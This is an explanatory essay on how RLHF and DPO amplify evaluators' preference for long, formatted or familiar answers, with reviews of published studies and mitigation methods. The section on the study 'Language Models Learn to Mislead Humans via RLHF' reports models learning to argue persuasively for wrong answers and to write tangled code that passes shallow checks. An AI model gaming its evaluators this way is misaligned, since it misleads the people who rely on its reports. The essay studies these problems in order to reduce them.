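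The same arithmetic applies to length. Suppose each extra word adds 0.001 to the score, so that evaluators choose an answer with 50 extra words 51.2% of the time. Suppose also that the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, with an average of 150 words and a standard deviation of 50. If evaluators compare pairs of these answers and nothing else affects their choices, the chosen answers will be about 2.5 words longer than the rejected ones on average. With $\lambda = 0.05$, training makes the average answer longer by

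$$\frac{0.001 \times 50^2}{0.05} = 50 \text{ words}$$

In this simplified case, the growth in the model's answers is the gap in the labels divided by $\lambda$, or 2.5 divided by 0.05.

Some features are also much easier for a model to add than others. Suppose the starting model includes a table in a third of its answers but gives the right date for Russia's change of calendar in only 2%. A table earns 0.2 points, while the right date earns only 0.1 because most evaluators didn't look up the date. With $\lambda = 0.1$, tables rise from 33% to 79% of answers, and the right date from 2% to 5%.

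DPO reaches a similar result. For each pair, with $y_w$ the chosen text and $y_l$ the rejected one, it minimises the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The expression in brackets is the chosen text's lead. For the 55–45 vote on the calendar answers, the average loss is lowest when the long answer leads by 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two logarithms must then differ by 2, so the long answer becomes 7.4 times as probable relative to the short one, and the model again writes it 88% of the time. This lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.688, so a developer watching the loss would see little sign of the large change in the model's behaviour.

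Many datasets record only one judgement per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the model favours the chosen text more strongly over the rejected one, so only the other pairs and the end of training limit how strong that preference becomes.

### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this growth in practice. They trained Llama-7B, a small model by today's standards, with reward models from three datasets, and measured length in tokens (words or parts of words).

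| Dataset | Where the preferences came from | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training | Share of the score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | Votes on a website | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

People only slightly preferred longer answers in WebGPT, yet the model's answers more than doubled in length after preference optimisation. The reward model seems to account for part of this increase. Its scores correlated with length at 0.72. It gave the two answers in most training pairs similar scores, and when the scores were far apart, the longer answer tended to score higher, even in pairs where the scores contradicted the human preference.

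The researchers estimated the last column by sorting answers into narrow length bands and measuring how much scores had risen within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. In a run with a stronger penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the figure was 15%.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for standard training. With 500 test questions, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the other datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other.

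Training for length alone must have changed more than the length of the answers. They averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as those from standard training, so similar length doesn't explain why both models won. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive instead. The result also depends on judges that were AI models imitating human annotators, and such judges have their own preference for length.

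Only the WebGPT preferences came from people hired to compare answers. RLCD's researchers told a model to write a good answer and a bad one, and labelled them accordingly. Nobody could have been impressed by the work behind the longer answers or too tired to check them, but the model trained on this dataset still learned to write longer answers. An increase in length is therefore poor evidence of effort bias unless something else connects the labels to effort.

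### Length under DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a small model on two datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as the texts in the datasets, and weakening the penalty for departing from the starting model made them longer still.

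The simplified rule above would predict growth of this size. Dividing the gap of 3.9 tokens in HH-RLHF by a weight of 0.1 gives 39 extra tokens, and a weight of 0.05 gives 78, enough to double a typical reply. This is only a rough check, because real lengths don't follow a normal distribution and training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

Park and colleagues emphasise another cause: the models' outputs had grown well beyond the lengths in their training data. If people slightly prefer 80 tokens to 76, that doesn't show whether they would prefer 160 to 80. They might well dislike the longer text, but the data contain no pair from which the model could learn this.

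A model can move further from its starting model without writing longer answers. When Park and colleagues added a penalty for length, some models moved further from the starting model than those trained under a strong general penalty, but their answers were about the same length.

Part of the growth may come from the DPO loss itself, which *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues is inherently sensitive to length. This is plausible because the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer text gives training more terms to change. With a modified loss, training on the same preferences produced answers that were 10% to 40% shorter and did better on tests. If this is right, evaluators' preferences are not the only reason a DPO model becomes wordy.

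### Longer answers with more headings

More recent models can change even more. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and another on the multilingual part. They then used each to train Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning and tested the resulting models on three sets of questions.

| Preferences used | Chosen answers longer than rejected ones by | Change in length after training | Headings per answer (0.6–0.7 before training) |
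|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.7% to 19.4% | +238% to +279% | 6.6 to 9.7 |
| Multilingual | 3.6% | −5% to 0% | 1.0 to 1.3 |

On one set, the average answer grew from about 1,800 characters to 6,900. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model exploited the English evaluators' preference for longer answers and went far beyond what the reward model had seen in training.

The comparison fits this explanation but isn't a controlled test, because the two groups of evaluators worked for different companies and judged answers to different questions in different languages. Headings also complicate it, since training with the multilingual preferences added far fewer of them than training with the English ones. Yet chosen answers in the multilingual data had 3.6 times as many headings as rejected ones, a wider gap than in any of the English parts. The effect of training evidently depends more on what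 the reward model learned than on the averages in the labels. When only the wrong answer in a pair was wordy, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual one's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

One of the published examples resembles the long calendar answer. The user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in ordinary letters. The starting model gave a tune and three short paragraphs of explanation. After training with the English preferences, it gave a guide to the notation, a tune called "Misty Morn", a line-by-line explanation, a list of software and five tips for composers. The explanation describes the last note as a whole note, but the settings at the top of the tune make it a half note. A beginner probably wouldn't notice the mistake, and the user hadn't asked for the explanation.

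Wang and colleagues defend the longer answers, arguing that users can skip what they don't need more easily than they can ask for what is missing, and that beginners may want the background. Many of the English evaluators had no special expertise, so they may have sincerely preferred answers written for beginners. If so, the extra material reflects a reasonable preference, though that preference probably doesn't justify nearly quadrupling the length.

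The trained models also did better on tests. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English preferences. But an older NVIDIA reward model raised it to 80.7 while making the answers only 18% longer, so about three quarters of the gain didn't require the large growth in length. AI judges assign these scores, and their bias towards long texts may explain some of the remaining gain.

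### Familiar wording

Training can also make a model repeat itself. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one every time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to typicality bias, a tendency of evaluators to favour familiar text. The paper gives processing fluency as one psychological cause of typicality bias, which would connect the bias to reading effort.

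They write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a question and so cancels out. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is. The starting model's probability stands for how typical the answer is, because the model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. If $\alpha$ is positive, evaluators prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Putting this reward into the solution of the RLHF objective gives

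$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose there are two equally good jokes, and the starting model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the first joke's share becomes

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 69\%$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent is 6 and the share is 92%. If it is 0, the share stays at 60%.

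The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from ratings in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct, and tested whether the answer rated more helpful was also the more typical one. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

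These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. The derivation uses the total, which is a hundred times larger for a hundred-token answer. The odds are easier to use. A factor of 1.42 corresponds to a lead of 0.35 points, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ training would multiply the more typical answer's relative odds by about 33. So the enlargement could still be substantial, even if the exponent is much closer to 1 than the estimates suggest.

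It is less clear that the preference is a bias. The two answers in a pair had equal ratings for correctness, but one could still have been clearer or better organised, and ordinary text is probably more coherent than unusual text on average. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that generated text is worse when it is very predictable or very improbable. A careful judge would therefore sometimes favour typical wording. Annotators also rated the answers individually, and the researchers paired them afterwards.

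Familiarity is a poor measure of how easy a text is to read. People generally read predictable words faster, but the standard wording of an insurance contract is hard to read even though it is highly predictable. A new joke can be surprising and still take only two seconds to read. The probability also comes from a language model, and a text that is probable under the model may not be familiar to a particular evaluator.

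AI judges show the same preference for more probable text. *Verbalized Sampling* found that language models gave the preferred text the higher probability in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs in a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, compared with 51.6% to 56.4% in Reddit summaries that people had labelled. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that AI judges' favouritism towards models from their own family shrank by 61% after allowing for how probable each judge found the text. The paper leaves open whether probability causes the preference. As with length, AI judges may have learned this preference from people.

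The starting model's tendencies and the training examples can also cause repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also cites a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and data.

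Even an accurate reward can narrow what a model writes. If the coffee joke about mugging really is 0.2 points better than its rival, the trained model will tell it 88% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. To show that reading effort contributes to the narrowing, researchers would need to collect human preferences over the same texts with and without something that makes reading harder, then train a model on each set of preferences.

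### Wrong answers that pass a short check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could check by running it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

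| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Across all questions, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved.

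The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the answers themselves had changed. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong options and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs had fewer separate functions and were more tangled, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

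The programming task comes closest to effort bias, because Wen and colleagues modelled its reward on evaluators who check only a little. Students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated better with the students' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49). When the researchers rewarded correctness instead in a control run, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

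In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models for this task never received the story. The language model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't recognise a correct answer, so training could only make the language model's arguments more persuasive.

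Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward model with the full stories and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But it didn't fall as the score rose, so the cut stories can't fully explain the original pattern.

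Wen and colleagues replied that they left information out by design, since real evaluators also lack the time to consult long sources. This is partly right, because a reward model that never sees the story is like an evaluator who never checks it and so has an attention multiplier of zero for correctness. But in the original paper they presented the set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention the cuts, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

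The critique leaves the human results partly intact. Evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. They cast doubt on how often normal training would produce such models. They also didn't retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

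Neither study varied how much effort evaluators put into the labels used for training. A direct test would have one group judge the programs in two minutes and another in an hour, then train a separate model on each group's verdicts. If effort bias affects the trained models, a new group of careful evaluators should find more hidden mistakes in programs from the model trained on the two-minute verdicts.

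## Ways to reduce the bias

Developers can try to reduce effort bias during judging, when training the reward model or the language model, or when comparing finished models. Changes to judging can address the effort of producing, reading and checking a text. Later corrections mostly address features a computer can count, such as words and headings.

### Changing how evaluators work

When evaluators earn a flat fee per pair, longer texts take them more time for the same pay. *Tracing How Annotators Think* kept the workload similar across participants by giving each one pairs that averaged 300 to 350 words, including the prompt, but it still paid no more for a long pair than for a short one.

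A company could instead set the evaluator's fee by the length of the texts. At $15 an hour and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, an evaluator would earn 57 cents for reading 550 words and 10 cents for reading 100, plus a fixed sum for deciding. This would remove a reason to dislike long answers, but she could still skim them for the same fee.

Comprehension questions could give evaluators a reason to read the whole response. PreferRead participants skipped more words towards the end of a response, so the questions should cover the end. An evaluator of the long calendar answer might be asked which other country the last paragraph mentions. She can answer "Russia" without knowing that the claim about Russia is false, so these questions encourage reading but not checking. They also penalise people who stop early for a good reason. PreferRead allowed for such people by discarding only the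 1.9% of trials in which someone had uncovered less than a tenth of the words.

Asking evaluators about accuracy and clarity separately is meant to stop credit for one from influencing their judgement of the other. This may help an evaluator who knows the facts but lets smooth prose sway her overall verdict, but not one who hasn't checked anything. Even with separate questions, one judgement can still affect another, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found with off-topic answers.

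Only help with checking makes the mistake easier to find. A tool could list the factual claims in each answer and put a passage from a reference work next to each one. The evaluator could then see in a few seconds that Russia changed its calendar in 1918, without having to suspect the sentence and look it up. But she may come to trust the tool too much, and it may miss the same mistakes or cite the wrong passage.

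A company could test such a tool by planting mistakes in answers and measuring how many its evaluators catch with and without help. Wu and Aji used this kind of material in *Style Over Substance*. They had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws, and found a bias in how they rated answers with factual errors. A company could test comprehension questions and pay for reading in the same way.

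Until a company does this, all four changes are proposals with a plausible rationale. Using a safeguard doesn't show that it works. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, told participants that they wouldn't accept judgements without a careful justification, and limited each person to three pairs per study, which should prevent fatigue. But they didn't collect judgements without these rules for comparison.

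Companies can also remove unreliable evaluators after collecting their ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the people who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. These labels therefore depend heavily on the choice of evaluators, but the figures don't show that the new verdicts are better. Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some verdicts. The filter also wouldn't catch a consistent preference for apparent effort.

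### Response times as a measure of strength

Recording how long each choice takes costs companies almost nothing. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to teach a reward model how far apart two texts' scores should be, as well as which text should score higher.

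Their method sorts comparisons into groups in which the times are comparable, such as choices by the same evaluator. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. Training looks for scores whose leads follow that order. For a group of two, where $s_1$ is the winner's lead in the faster comparison and $s_2$ its lead in the slower one, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

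Each 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero that always comes last, which pushes both real leads above zero. Leads of 1 and 1 give a value of 0.31, leads of 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.39, and those same unequal leads in the wrong order give 0.19, so the faster choice ends up with the larger lead. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers first tested the method in simulations they designed so that quick choices reflected strong preferences. It matched the standard model with 61% to 83% of the data. They then tried it on MultiPref, whose annotators also said whether each preference was clear or slight. The table gives the average scores of 30 reward models of each kind on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

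| How the method ranked the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (standard Bradley–Terry training) | 52.6 |
| At random | 47.7 |
| By response time | 47.2 |
| By the annotator's own statement (clear or slight) | 53.2 |
| By agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the recorded time included everything the annotators did for a pair, such as rating truthfulness separately and writing a justification. Asking separate questions may therefore make response times less useful, unless the software records the overall choice before it asks anything else.

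An evaluator may also choose slowly just because the texts are long. At 240 words a minute, the two calendar answers take about two and a quarter minutes to read, and two 50-word answers take 25 seconds. An evaluator could find the calendar pair easy and the short pair nearly impossible to decide, and still spend five times as long on the calendar pair. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only between texts of similar length judged by the same person.

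Adjusting response times for text length accounts for reading but not for checking. Suppose an evaluator judges two pairs of equal length. She skims one in 40 seconds and picks the answer with the table. She spends four minutes on the other, looks up a date and finds a decisive mistake. Because the method treats faster choices as stronger preferences, it rates the skimmed choice as stronger, although she had much better grounds for the slow one. If evaluators often hurry in this way, using response times could strengthen effort bias.

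Agreement clearly helped in this test, but it has a similar weakness. If all four annotators miss the mistake about Russia, the method learns that the long answer is better by a wide margin.

### Adding pairs that contradict the pattern

Some remedies leave the human choices unchanged and alter what the reward model learns from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs that contradict an unwanted pattern. To counter a preference for length, they took pairs in which neither response was especially long and had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected one. They then created a new pair in which the originally chosen response beats the lengthened one, since padding shouldn't make a losing response win. They mixed these pairs with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, to avoid changing the data too much, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

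They measured miscalibration, their term for how often a reward model disagreed with the human majority on their test pairs. It fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but the improvement was very uneven. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
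| List formatting | +4.7 |

Results for sycophancy and lists got slightly worse because the reward model had no excess preference for these features, so training against them overshot. Developers should therefore measure how strongly a reward model prefers a feature before trying to correct that preference.

The gain for length was small even though the corrected models chose longer answers much less often. A model can choose longer answers as often as people do but in different pairs. If people and a model each pick the longer answer in 34% of pairs, independently of each other, they disagree about 45% of the time. The extra pairs can teach a model to give length less credit without teaching it which longer answers people prefer.

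This method deals with visible signs of production effort. A developer could adapt it to checking effort by planting a mistake in a copy of a good answer and labelling the original as better. She would know the right label because she planted the mistake. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones language models make on their own.

### Separate scores for length and quality

A reward model can also learn to keep its preference for length apart from the rest. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two has to predict the human choices in the usual way. Training also minimises

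$$\left|\rho(r_Q, L)\right| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $\rho$ is a correlation. This is lowest when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score has no correlation with it. A further term discourages the two scores from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developers discard the length score and use only the quality score to train the language model.

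They tested this on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In the test data, people had chosen the longer response 66% of the time.

| Accuracy of the reward model | Standard | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Pairs in which people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Pairs in which people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

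The quality score's correlation with length was close to zero, and overall accuracy barely fell. But the score still did worse than guessing on pairs where people had chosen the shorter response. Perhaps the longer responses in those pairs had other attractive features, such as lists or more detail, that the correction didn't cover.

The language models trained on this score also did better. Eight students preferred these models' answers to answers of about the same length from models trained with an ordinary reward model. The students' guidelines told them to value directness and brevity, so they weren't typical evaluators. A plain penalty on length also helped, but less. *ODIN* suggests that it helped less because it can remove only a linear relation between length and score.

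A quality score that doesn't correlate with length can also be wrong. If longer answers in a dataset are better on average because many of them add useful information, an accurate quality score must correlate with length. *ODIN*'s training removes the part of the correlation that reflects quality along with the bias.

### Trusting some labels less than others

Standard training treats every choice as equally reliable. Developers can instead multiply the difference in scores by a number $\beta$ that is lower for less reliable choices. Economists would call $\beta$ the evaluator's rationality, and it has the same role as Xing's attention multiplier.

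The difficult part is deciding which choices to distrust. *Scalable oversight by accounting for unreliable feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, lowers $\beta$ for whole comparisons that seem hard, judging by signals such as clicks and time spent. This makes sense if inattention only adds noise, but it can backfire if inattention also makes evaluators fall back on a default. Suppose 55 of 100 evaluators choose the long calendar answer, and the developer sets $\beta$ to 0.25 for all of them because the pair is hard to check. The long answer's estimated lead then has to grow from 0.2 to 0.8 to reproduce the same split. The fitted model would then imply that the evaluators sensed a large difference despite the difficulty, and the direction of that difference would be wrong.

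Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set $\beta$ separately for each label, depending on which response the evaluator chose. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the probability at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice that the judge considers 20% likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one at 80% gets 0.05. If 75 evaluators make the biased choice and 25 make the correct one, the 25 correct labels initially pull the scores about six times as hard as the 75 biased ones. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority, which isn't possible when every label counts the same.

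The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about well-known errors of reasoning, such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). The simulated evaluators preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of two question sets, a small language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after ordinary training on the evaluators' labels, and 67.6% after training on the adjusted labels.

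This large effect depends almost entirely on how well the judge recognises the bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

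None of the questions concerned impressive tables or unread paragraphs. To use the method against effort bias, a developer would need a judge that can detect when someone chose the long calendar answer because it looked like more work, or without noticing its mistake. AI judges also tend to favour longer texts, so they may be bad at detecting when apparent work influenced a choice. A judge given the date of Russia's calendar change could detect when someone missed the mistake, but the developer could then also show evaluators that date before they choose.

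### Penalising length during training

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and make long answers costly for the language model. In RLHF, they subtract $\alpha$ points from an answer's score for each token or word. Park and colleagues worked out the equivalent for DPO, which has no separate score to subtract from. They assume that people choose according to a reward $r(y)$, but that the model should maximise $r(y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length. Solving this in the same way as the original objective gives the loss

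$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

Only the last two terms are new. They account for part of the win when the chosen text is longer, so the language model changes less. A win by a shorter text counts as stronger evidence of quality, so the model changes more.

With this loss, the models' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. Park and colleagues then compared models trained with the length penalty to models whose answers were about as long because of a strong general penalty for departing from the starting model. GPT-4 preferred the models with the length penalty, whose win rates were nearly 20% better on Anthropic's dialogues and nearly 15% better on Reddit summaries. So if a developer wants shorter answers, penalising length directly harms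 quality less than penalising every departure from the starting model.

However, the penalty applies equally to padding and useful content. In the calendar example, the long answer has about 460 more words than the short one and leads by 0.2. Now suppose someone else asks how to convert birth dates from 1895 to 1917 in Russian registers to the modern calendar. A 30-word answer says to add 12 days. A 300-word answer explains that this works only until February 1900 and that later dates need 13 days, and it shows how to handle each case. Suppose it also leads by 0.2, because few evaluators know the rule. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 0.001 points per word, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes each answer half the time.

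| | Leap-year question | Conversion question |
|---|---|---|
| What the extra words contain | Mostly padding, and a mistake | The rule for most of the period |
| Longer answer's lead without a penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for the extra words | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Longer answer's lead after the penalty | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| How often the model writes it without a penalty | 88% | 88% |
| How often the model writes it with the penalty | 7% | 33% |

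The penalty works as intended on the leap-year question, but on the conversion question it usually leads the model to give an answer that is wrong for most of the period.

A weaker penalty of 0.0006 points per word would rank both pairs correctly, but only because the padding in this example is longer than the useful explanation. If the conversion answer also needed 460 extra words, no penalty per word could remove the padded answer's lead and keep the conversion answer's. A reward model that gave the conversion answer a bigger lead for its extra rule would solve the problem, but this again depends on evaluators noticing the rule's value.

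### Comparing models at equal length

A developer who trains models to be concise may see them fall in rankings that reward length. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted it to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit the equation

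$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\text{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

to the judge's choices. Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is, and sd is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so each extra word matters less as the gap grows. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of request $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the requests:

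$$100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\theta + \psi\gamma_x)\right]$$

Suppose a model's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with $\theta = -0.2$ and $\phi = 1$, and ignore differences between requests. The judge picks the model about 64% of the time. Without the length term, this falls to 45%, so the judge would pick the baseline more often if the answers were equally long.

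Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, for brief or detailed answers and comparing these with its ordinary answers.

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| No special instruction | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

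The correction removes most of the advantage of asking for detail. Concise answers still lose slightly more often than they win, which may be correct if they leave out something useful. The correction also brings the model rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena's voters, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports using it to predict human votes, but doesn't show that the result is free of length bias, because those voters also tend to favour longer answers.

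The correction can fail when length and quality are too closely correlated. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where they were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The equation attributed the losses to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the equation could attribute to length lowered this to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the estimate needs both long and short answers from every model, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. The paper suggests asking a model for shorter or longer answers when its ordinary ones are too uniform in length.

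Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\Delta x_k$$

The $s$ terms are the two models' scores. Each $\Delta x_k$ is the difference between their answers in one feature, either length or the number of headings, lists or bold passages, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's average effect on votes. Ranking the models by $s$ alone changed their order noticeably, which helped explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini had ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low.

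LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. LMArena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. Headings may too, since a model that organises its material well may also understand it better. In that case, style control takes away some credit that the model deserves.

Organisers still use such corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, with results from September 2025, describes a ranking by human votes that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time can matter because a wait can annoy people or create a labour illusion. In February 2026, Arena published the code behind its ranking as the package Arena-Rank. By October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also covered separate leaderboards for web development and AI agents. Word and heading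 counts are poor measures of how laborious a finished website looks, so these comparisons would need other measures of apparent effort.

All these rankings still depend on what voters or AI judges notice. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of a model's performance. So a developer who wants to know whether a model gets facts right should also test it on questions with known answers.

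### Mistakes that a length correction leaves in place

Correcting for length and style doesn't help evaluators catch factual mistakes. Suppose a language model writes two versions of the long calendar answer with the same table, headings and word count, but one says that Russia changed its calendar in 1918 and the other says it did so in the eighteenth century. Evaluators who don't check the date choose each version half the time. A length penalty lowers both scores equally, and ODIN and style control have no difference in length or style to correct. A short answer can also contain the mistake, since it takes up only one sentence.

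More checking changes the result. If a share $q$ of evaluators notice the mistake and the rest choose at random, the correct version wins $(1+q)/2$ of the votes. Suppose the starting model gives the right date in 2% of its answers and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

| Evaluators who notice the mistake | Votes for the correct version | Correct version's lead | Trained model gives the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
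| None | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 0.62 | 91% |

Training that amplifies a small bias also amplifies the effect of a small amount of careful checking. A tool that helped another fifth of the evaluators find the mistake would improve accuracy here more than any correction for length.

The table is based on the assumption that the reward model can recognise the right date in answers that nobody has judged. To do that for other questions about Russian records, the model has to learn from the votes that the date matters, not just that evaluators preferred one of two nearly identical texts.
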